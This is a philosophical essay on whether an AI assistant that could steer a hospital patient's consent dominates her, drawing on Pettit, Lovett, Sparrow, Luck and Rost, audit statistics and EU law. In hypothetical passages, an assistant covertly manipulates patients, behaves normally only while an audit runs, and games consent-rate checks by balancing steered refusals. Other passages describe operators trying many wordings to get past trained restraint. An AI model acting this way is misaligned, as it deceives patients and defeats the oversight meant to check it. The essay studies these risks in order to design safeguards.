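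It may seem odd that a phobia can free other people from domination when a principle can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ian Shapiro's example of a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is widely known to attack only Black children. Most people would hesitate to say that he dominates the white children as much as the Black children. Pettit can reply that the white children are far safer, but that their safety depends on the bully's prejudice, which might change. This reply is less convincing when the restraint is a good conscience, because a nurse who has acted on her principles for forty years may be less dangerous than one restrained by a phobia that medication might cure.

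So Pettit can't prefer the phobia on the grounds that it is more reliable. A better reason is that the frightened nurse can't choose whether to give the injection, so the patient doesn't depend on her decision. He does depend on the principled nurse's decision, even if she is certain to decide well.

It also matters who can remove the protection. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make people immune to a disease just by being in their blood. The assistant's training differs from antibodies because it is in the assistant rather than in Ana, the person it protects, and she can't examine it or make sure it stays.

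### A superintelligence that never wants to harm us

The same dispute about restraint arises on a much larger scale over superintelligence, which means an AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that if people were lucky, such machines might decide to keep them as pets. Many of those who worry about this have tried to work out how to make the machines friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. His argument runs roughly as follows:

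1. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices without having to answer to them, even if it never wants to.
2. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
3. So only its own wishes would stop it from interfering.
4. Making it friendly would give it kinder wishes but would leave it with the same power.
5. So a friendly superintelligence would still dominate humanity.

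Sparrow then considers three responses from the machine's defenders. They could say that it would interfere only for people's good, but Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. They could design it to ask people what they want and then do it. Sparrow grants that this has some merit, but a government that consults its citizens leaves them free only if they could also overthrow it, and humans couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. Finally, they could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow thinks this pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still concludes that people would be subject to its whims, because it could harm them if it wanted to.

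He allows that people would keep their freedom in one case, where the machine *could not* act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with this limit would still be an agent. He also thinks fixing the machine's motives would be dangerous, because its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

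This exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Sparrow objects that a machine that never wants to harm people could still do so if it wanted to. The same is true of a machine designed to be unable to want to, because nothing would stop it from acting if it somehow did. It differs from the frightened nurse, who couldn't give the injection even if she wanted to. Sparrow could appeal to Pettit's phrase about putting interference "off the menu", since an agent can't choose something it can never consider. But then he would have to drop the test of what the machine could do if it wanted to.

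Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God* by replacing the machine with God. He borrows Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. God would have more power over people than any machine. They couldn't overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal, and if he interfered for their good, they would have no control over it. So if Sparrow is right, people who value their freedom should hope there is no God. Luck expects this conclusion to trouble anyone who would like God to exist, though a determined republican could accept it.

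Luck doesn't dispute that God or a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but he denies that people should want to be completely free. He compares two possible futures in which people grow decadent and decide to destroy any alien civilization that might threaten their comforts. In the first, their superintelligence can't act against their interests, and they wipe out or subdue all other sentient life. In the second, the superintelligence can act against their interests, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second is plainly better. He concludes that people should want only "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while leaving room for a power that would interfere only when that was right. He also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

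The two futures show that it can be good for someone to stop people from doing something terrible. Republicans already accept this, since they want laws against murder. But Luck compares only a machine that can never act against people's interests with one that does so whenever it judges this right. He leaves out a machine that may stop people only under rules those people have set, as the friend with the key to the drinks cupboard does. Luck might answer that decadent people would change the rules first, but any constitution carries that risk.

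Luck's examples have little bearing on Ana. Keeping her records private would not destroy anyone, and she is an adult, a difference that Luck says matters in the comparison with parents. He is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

Luck is more convincing about agency. Most people can't genuinely wish to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. God, as Luck describes him, can't form any immoral or irrational wish. So an AI could be unable to want certain things and still be an agent, which makes one of Sparrow's doubts about limiting the machine's desires much weaker.

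The comparison with God also shows that the scope of a restraint matters. God's goodness rules out cruelty, but it doesn't stop him from overruling people for their own good. Suppose a developer perfectly trains the assistant never to steer patients *against their interests*. The assistant can still steer Ana whenever it judges that sharing her records would help her, or at least do her no harm. To remove its power over her answer, the developer would have to make it unable to steer her, whatever its reason.

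For a superintelligence, Sparrow's pessimism about outside checks may be justified. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains that republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions. A central bank can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can change its mandate, and occasionally do. If the domination comes from the gap in ability between an AI and its overseers, institutional reform doesn't remove the source of the domination. A formal right to override the AI is no use to people who can't exercise it. The paper adds that Pettit's theory was not designed to explain what it would mean to contest the decisions of something far more capable than the people contesting them.

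The managers can switch off the hospital's assistant, even if it is far better at persuasion than Ana is at resisting. Sparrow's conclusion that people should stop research that might lead to superintelligence doesn't apply to the assistant, because the hospital can limit what it does.

### Restraint that someone else can undo

No one can retrain God, so Luck's comparison leaves out the hospital and the developer, who can change the assistant's goals or replace it. When republicans say that a kind master might turn cruel, they usually imagine a change of heart, but the assistant could change because a manager gave it a new instruction after a month of poor results.

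For the same reason, the assistant's own inability doesn't limit the power of the people who run it. If the developer has trained it so that it cannot steer anyone, whatever its goal, the assistant has no power over Ana's answer. But the hospital has that power if it can rent a more persuasive product next week, and so does the developer if it can reverse the training. The plantation owner is in a similar position if his overseer physically can't use a whip but he has a list of others who can.

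Training can still protect Ana from the hospital. Pettit asks for a check that is external to the party holding the power, and the developer's training is internal to the assistant but external to the hospital. If the managers tell the assistant to steer patients and it won't, they face a check that doesn't depend on their good will. This reduces their power over Ana, provided that they can't easily change products or talk the developer into changing the training. It doesn't reduce the developer's power over her.

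How much protection she gets depends on how many times the managers can try. Suppose each new wording of their instruction has a separate 2% chance of getting past the assistant's training. One attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of finding a wording that works is about even with 35 attempts and about 87% with 100. Once they find one, they can use it on every patient. A test that measured only the assistant's refusal rate would give a score of 98%, which makes the hospital's power look much smaller than it is.

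The persuasion experiments of 2026 suggest that operators can sometimes overcome a model's trained restraint with little effort. In the bookshop experiment, and in those by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and by Velez and colleagues, the researchers were in the hospital's position. They told chatbots to persuade people covertly, and whatever training the models had did not stop them from doing it.

These experiments show what an operator can get a chatbot to do, but not how often it would steer people without such instructions, which is the chance that liberals want to know. An assistant could be very unlikely to steer Ana on its own and still do it readily if a manager asked.

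A developer could help by publishing a rule against manipulating users and training its models to put that rule above a customer's instructions. Patients would then know what to expect, and a hospital that wanted to steer them would have to get around the training or find another supplier. But the developer would usually remain free to change the rule. The wording also matters, because a rule that forbids only false statements would allow every literally true statement the assistant makes in version 1.

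Even good test results go out of date, because they apply to one version of an assistant, with the instructions and information it had at the time. If the developer retrains it in April, or the hospital gives it access to patients' past conversations, a test from March may reveal little about the assistant Ana uses in June.

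## Checks that would take the power away or put it under the person's control

Republicans want protection for Ana that doesn't depend on the assistant's character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* contrasts this aim with that of the old "mirror for princes" literature, which tried to make rulers better people. Republicans instead try to curb a master's power or make other people less dependent on him.

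### What republicans accept as a check

Equal power isn't always enough to prevent domination. Andreas Schmidt imagines two gunslingers of exactly equal skill in a place without law. Whoever draws first can end all of the other's choices, so Schmidt thinks they dominate each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Lovett gave up the view that domination requires unequal power because of this argument. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that the gunslingers depend on each other's will but are not dominated, because domination is about unequal status.

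Neither gunslinger is safe, whoever is right. If Ana had software that could manipulate the hospital's managers as skilfully as theirs could manipulate her, the two sides would be more equal but her choice would be no more secure. Equal power helps when it lets people defend themselves, as in Pettit's examples of filing for divorce and organizing a strike, both of which the law must allow.

Laws can also forbid interference directly, though they rarely make it impossible. A violent husband can still hit his wife, but he now risks prison if he does. A penalty replaces the powerful party's option with a penalized one, just as it would replace Ana's. If a regulator fines hospitals for steering patients, the managers can no longer steer Ana without risking a fine.

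People also need a way to contest how others use power over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three requirements for this in a republican democracy: decision-makers must give reasons open to public debate, everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and impartial forums must hear the objections. A hospital that sends complaints about its assistant to the office that wrote the assistant's instructions fails the third requirement.

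People are less dependent when they can leave easily. A worker who can easily find an equally good job has little to fear from a boss, and Lovett's early work suggests that such a worker probably isn't dominated. Changing hospitals halfway through her treatment would be very hard for Ana. But she can avoid the assistant without leaving the hospital if reception will give her a paper form and nobody treats her worse for asking.

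Shared democratic control is the most demanding check. In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes three powers a state might use to dominate its citizens, and a hospital could have a version of each. A state has corralling power if it can force people to live under it or stop them from leaving. It has discriminatory power if it can treat similar people differently as it pleases. It has discretionary power if it must treat everyone alike but can choose whatever uniform laws it wants. A hospital that can tailor its wording to each patient has discriminatory power. The fixed form in version 3 removes that power, but if the managers alone decide what the form contains, they keep discretionary power over every patient's answer.

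### Whether public rules are enough

Republicans disagree about how much say patients would need in the form. In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Lovett (2012) argues for a procedural view, on which power stops being arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows them. Pettit thinks the people under the power must also control it.

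Lovett imagines a society in which one group has unlimited power over the others. The weaker groups can't challenge this, so they ask only that the powerful group write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett thinks this reduces domination. In his earlier work he even accepted that apartheid might have ceased to be domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, though it would still have been oppressive.

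That conclusion is hard to accept, but the reasoning behind it has some merit. Suppose a society that once let a powerful man harass his neighbour however he liked now allows him only to put the neighbour in the stocks, not to whip him. The neighbour had no say in the rule, but what happens to him no longer depends entirely on what the powerful man wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the qualification that when a dominant group makes the rules by itself, as white Americans did under the Jim Crow segregation laws, the rules may restrain each member while strengthening the group.

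The hospital could publish its tailoring rules. Patients who worry about privacy would hear mostly about encryption, and patients recovering from serious illness would hear mostly about the people the research might help. An independent inspector would make sure that the assistant followed the rules exactly. By Lovett's standard, the hospital would then have much less arbitrary power over Ana's answer, because she could look up how the assistant would treat her. He could still object to the steering on other grounds. Pettit would say that the hospital still dominates her, because patients have no control over the rules.

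Suppose that the patients elect a council, which tells the assistant every morning what to emphasize that day. The patients collectively have a good deal of control, but on Monday nobody knows what the assistant will stress on Tuesday. Lovett would call this power arbitrary. Pettit wouldn't be satisfied either, because he also wants laws to be stable and uniform.

Pettit's view also faces a difficulty, because if 10,000 patients elect the council, Ana's vote gives her almost no control over what it does. Republicans could say that she needs only a fair share of control, but then the definition of domination depends on a moral judgment about fairness. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test", which he illustrates with a public decision to build a prison near someone's home. If citizens share equally in an adequate system of control, the unlucky neighbour has good reason to think that the decision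 would have gone the same way without any ill will from the authorities. Ana could reasonably take the same attitude to an approved wording that she dislikes, provided that patients like her had as much chance as anyone to influence it.

Ingham and Lovett (2022) are less optimistic, arguing in *Domination and democratic legislation* that a new legislative authority always creates a new site of domination, even if it is democratic. A patients' council with the power to rewrite the form would therefore have some power over Ana, which raises, on a small scale, Simpson's question about who guards the guardians.

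Lovett still wants officials to answer to the people they govern. In a review of Lovett's 2022 book *The Well-Ordered Republic*, MacGilvray (2023) lists popular control as one of the book's three main principles, alongside reducing domination and having law control the use of force. MacGilvray also notes that Lovett lets other values outweigh non-domination in special cases, such as parenting. A hospital might use this exception to defend an assistant that can answer patients' questions but has some power to steer them. The hospital would have to show that the answers are worth the loss of freedom and that a more restricted assistant couldn't provide them.

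In Ana's case, the two views are closer than they look. A patients' council is useless unless something makes the assistant follow its decisions, so Pettit needs the reliable enforcement that Lovett describes. A published rule protects nobody if the managers can rewrite it at will. Lovett can agree, because he requires constraints to hold when circumstances change, and the managers' wishes are among the circumstances most likely to change. So someone outside management has to control changes to the rule, most obviously the patients or their representatives, since the records are theirs.

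### Six measures the hospital could take

The hospital could protect Ana's choice in several ways, and most of them would leave someone able to steer her.

| Measure | Effect on the power to steer her | Who could still steer her |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed form that the assistant cannot alter | Removes the assistant's power over the wording | Whoever writes the form |
| A separate party who asks | Removes the hospital's power, if the party is independent | The party who asks |
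| An independent adviser for Ana | Weakens the power | The adviser, or the assistant if she doesn't consult the adviser |
| Logs open to outsiders | Deters its use | Anyone whose steering looks innocent in the logs |
| Withdrawal that undoes the data use | Repairs the harm | The assistant, as before |
| Penalties and appeal | Deter its use, and repair harm if an appeal succeeds | Anyone who expects to escape or can afford the fine |

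A fixed form is the simplest of these, but the assistant may talk to Ana before she sees it. Suppose the assistant is explaining a blood test a week earlier and mentions that a system trained on records like hers caught the problem early. She is already grateful by the time she reads the neutral form. To prevent this, the hospital would have to stop the assistant from discussing the research anywhere else, or at least give it approved answers for patients who ask.

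The hospital could instead pay a patients' association to ask patients for consent. Paying per consent would give the association a reason to steer people too, so a flat fee would be better, with a contract that the hospital can't cancel if too few patients agree. The association also shouldn't see anyone's chart, though this would protect patients less than one might expect, because the persuasion experiments suggest that a one-sided case can work well without personal details.

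An adviser could warn Ana that she has heard only one side. Suppose good advice would prevent the assistant from overturning four out of five of the refusals it would otherwise overturn. The assistant's chance of success with a patient who leans toward no would then fall from 75% to 15%, provided the patient uses the adviser. If a quarter of these patients do, the average chance falls only to 60%. The hospital could spend more to have the adviser speak to everyone, but the adviser would then have some power over everyone's answer.

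Logs are of limited use because the tailored wording contains no false statements, so a reviewer who reads one conversation about encryption will see nothing wrong with it. To find the pattern, the reviewer would have to compare hundreds of conversations and know which patients were anxious, which means looking at their charts. This would expose patients who worry about strangers reading their files to more of the same. A hospital could reduce this problem by giving the reviewer only a few relevant facts about each patient, without names.

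Withdrawal works best if the hospital delays training. It could also keep a list of the records used to train each version of its system, so that it can retrain the system without Ana's if she changes her mind. But a steered patient seldom knows she was steered, so she has no particular reason to withdraw. Since AI's effect on people's opinions can fade within months, the hospital could wait six months, write to each patient with the standard wording, and use only the records of those who confirm. This would catch many mistakes before they did any harm, but it would slow the research and exclude willing patients who never opened the letter.

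Penalties must account for how likely the hospital is to get caught. Suppose it asks 10,000 patients a year and earns £20 for each consent. Tailored wording would bring 1,500 more consents, worth £30,000. If a regulator would catch it four times in five, a fine of £37,500 cancels the expected profit. If the chance is one in fifty, the fine has to be £1.5 million. Appeals have the same weakness as withdrawal, because Ana can't tell from her own conversation that the assistant fitted its words to her. An association that can complain on behalf of all patients is more likely to find the pattern.

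### What an audit of consent rates can detect

An auditor could look for steering without reading any conversations. The auditor would assign some patients to the assistant and others to a neutral form, at random, and compare how many in each group consent. Suppose that 80% consent on the form. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Each group then needs about this many patients:

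n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

p₀ is the consent rate with the form and p₁ is the rate with the assistant. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the assistant tries to steer every patient who would refuse and succeeds three times in four, p₁ is 0.95. The sum in square brackets is then 0.16 + 0.0475, the squared difference is 0.0225, and the answer is 73.

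| What the assistant does | Consent rate | Patients needed in each group | Refusals it overturns during the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to steer every would-be refuser | 95% | 73 | 11 |
| Raises consent by four points | 84% | about 1,440 | 58 |
| Tries to steer 10% of would-be refusers | 81.5% | about 10,800 | about 160 |
| Tries to steer 1% of would-be refusers | 80.15% | about 1.1 million | about 1,670 |

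The assistant would produce the four-point rise if it steered patients as effectively as the chatbot that secretly promoted books steered its users. If the hospital asks 200 patients a day, half of them with the form, the auditor can detect the most aggressive steering within a day and the four-point rise in about two weeks. If the assistant steered 1% of the patients who would otherwise refuse, the auditor would need about thirty years to detect it. Rarer steering affects more people before the auditor can expect to notice it (last column), because the required sample grows faster than the effect shrinks.

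Regular audits would still help. Managers who ordered the assistant to steer everyone could expect an auditor to catch them quickly, and a large enough fine should deter them. But audits are not enough, because they measure what the assistant does, while republicans are worried about what it could do. The assistant in version 2 gets the same 80% as the form, so even an audit of a hundred million patients would find no difference between them.

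A comparison of consent rates can also be hard to interpret. Honest answers to patients' questions might reassure some and put off others. In the survey about software that drafts clinical notes, a fuller explanation was followed by much lower consent. If good answers lowered consent by four points and steering raised it by four, the auditor would see no change. A rise might come from patients understanding the request better rather than from steering. An auditor who finds a difference still has to read some of the conversations.

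The average can also hide steering within a small group. If an assistant steered only the 300 patients with a rare disease that interests the company that trained it, the hospital's overall rate would barely change. The auditor could examine each group of patients separately, but steering is harder to detect in small groups, and someone has to think of the right groups. An assistant that could recognize an audit might also keep to the standard wording until the audit ended.

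### What European law requires

If Ana's hospital were in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, would impose some of these checks. Under Article 7, an organization that relies on someone's consent must be able to show that the person gave it. A written request for consent must be clear and easy to distinguish from other matters. Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting, so if Ana can say yes with one tap, the hospital can't make her write a letter to withdraw. Withdrawing lets her stop further use of her data, but it doesn't make earlier use unlawful, and Article 7 doesn't give her a right to have that use undone. She can complain to an independent authority, which can impose fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

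Recital 43, in the regulation's introductory text, comes closest to the republican view. Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but are not binding. Under this one, consent should not be a valid ground for using someone's data where a clear imbalance between that person and the organization makes it unlikely that they consented freely, especially where the organization is a public authority. The relationship between the parties therefore matters as well as what the organization did.

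However, it treats the imbalance as a reason to doubt consent in a specific situation, not as a bar to consent in every unequal relationship. It also concerns a different imbalance from the one that distinguishes versions 2 and 3. A patient who urgently needs treatment at a public hospital depends on the hospital just as much whether she answers an assistant or a fixed form. A regulator might doubt her consent in both versions and accept a healthy former patient's consent in both.

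The EU may soon change these rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed a position on 21 October 2026 on simplifying the law on data, privacy and cyber reporting. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, says this is only a position for negotiations with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its own in February 2027. A new Article 88 bis would let organizations use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the ground of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent, though people could still object.

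The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the change would automatically put AI companies' interests above people's rights. On KIberblick's less drastic reading, organizations would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The exception for health data is much narrower. It covers only data that ends up in a training set incidentally, and an organization that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. A hospital that deliberately collects medical records for training wouldn't qualify, so it would still need Ana's consent or some other legal ground.

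For other kinds of data, the change would remove the assistant's power to steer people's consent, because nobody would ask for their consent. Republicans could hardly welcome this, since the company would then make the decision itself, and people who disliked it would have to find out about it and object.

The Council's text on cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking, would do more to protect refusals. It requires sites to let visitors refuse with one click and bars them from asking again for the same purpose for at least four months. A similar limit would help hospital patients. If an assistant asks every week and has a separate 5% chance of changing a refusal each time, it will get a yes from about 58% of refusers within seventeen weeks.

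The European Commission had proposed something stronger. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, people would have been able to save their cookie preferences centrally in their browsers, and websites would have had to respect them, but the Council dropped the idea. Refusing cookies in advance resembles the drinker's instructions to the friend with the key, because the person decides once, on their own terms, and a website has no chance to influence their answer.

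Another part of the Council's position could make logs less useful. KIberblick reports that organizations would find it easier to reject unfounded or excessive requests from people to see their own data, though it is not clear how much easier. Patients may need to request their data to find out what an assistant told them.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The AI part of the same reform package, in force since July 2026, postponed some of the Act's deadlines, as KIberblick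 notes, but this ban already applied.

The ban might not cover even version 1. For the patients whose answers the steering changed, a regulator would have to show that sharing the records was likely to cause significant harm, which would be difficult if the company kept the records safe. The ban doesn't cover version 2, because the assistant uses no manipulative technique on anyone. A harm threshold makes sense in a law that bans products outright, but it can't protect people from domination, because people can be dominated without being harmed.

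The Digital Services Act has no such threshold, and it is not among the laws that KIberblick lists in the Council's package. Its Article 25 forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It targets designs like the pale grey "no" button. But the article applies to platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, not to a hospital's assistant, and it excludes practices that the GDPR already covers. A patient in Ana's position would therefore have to rely mainly on the GDPR, which regulates how the hospital asks and what it does with the answer, but does not forbid the hospital to have an assistant that could steer her.

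### Overseers who cannot follow what they oversee

Most of these checks depend on somebody recognizing steering. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost argues that theories of good government assume the people in charge and the people under them have roughly comparable minds. Pettit's idea of contestation is an example, because people can contest an interference only if they can tell that it was arbitrary. Rost's main subject is a superintelligence with a limited role in government, but the argument also applies to less powerful systems if their abilities grow faster than people's means of understanding them.

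Rost describes accountability as having three parts. An institution has to be open about what it does, justify its decisions to someone, and face consequences if it performs badly. One part can be weak in a central bank while the others still work. The bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can question its governors and eventually replace them. If an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, all three parts weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance for themselves.

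The same could happen to the hospital's checks. Suppose Ana's adviser, an appeals panel and an outsider who reads the logs each miss one case of steering in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of cases. If they all miss the same cases because those are too subtle for any human to notice, all three will miss 20%, and two of the three checks will have added nothing.

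It matters why overseers can't follow a system. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about software that predicted whether offenders would commit more crimes, the developer withheld the method as a trade secret, but people could have understood it if they had seen it. Rost calls this opacity, and distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, where people couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access. The assistant's steering in version 1 is only opaque, because anyone who sees both the patient's chart and the conversation can work out why the assistant dwelt on encryption.

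One might object that Rost's result is circular, because if good government requires that citizens can understand and contest what those in power do, a system that nobody can understand is bound to fail. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standard, and that central banks largely pass its test of accountability. This shows that the standard doesn't condemn everything, but not that it is the right one for a system no human could follow. Rost accepts that some of the failures may reveal limits in the theory.

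Rost also suggests some ways the argument might fail. One is that there could be limits that hold however capable the system is. This is the best reply in the hospital's case, because Ana doesn't have to out-argue an assistant that can only show her a fixed form. Nobody has yet demonstrated such limits for a superintelligence.

People could also restrict AI to tasks whose results they can judge without following the reasoning. An audit of consent rates works this way, since the auditor only has to count. But Rost warns that a much more capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it. An assistant could get particular patients' records by steering those patients to consent and an equal number of others to refuse, which would keep the consent rate at exactly 80%.

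The last possibility is for Ana's adviser to be another AI system, one as good at spotting manipulation as the hospital's assistant is at using it. It would need to come from a different developer, because two copies of the same model might overlook the same tricks. If the two systems disagreed, Ana might not be able to judge which was right, but she could use the paper form whenever her adviser objected. She would depend on the adviser to some extent, but she could dismiss it, which she can't do with the hospital's assistant.
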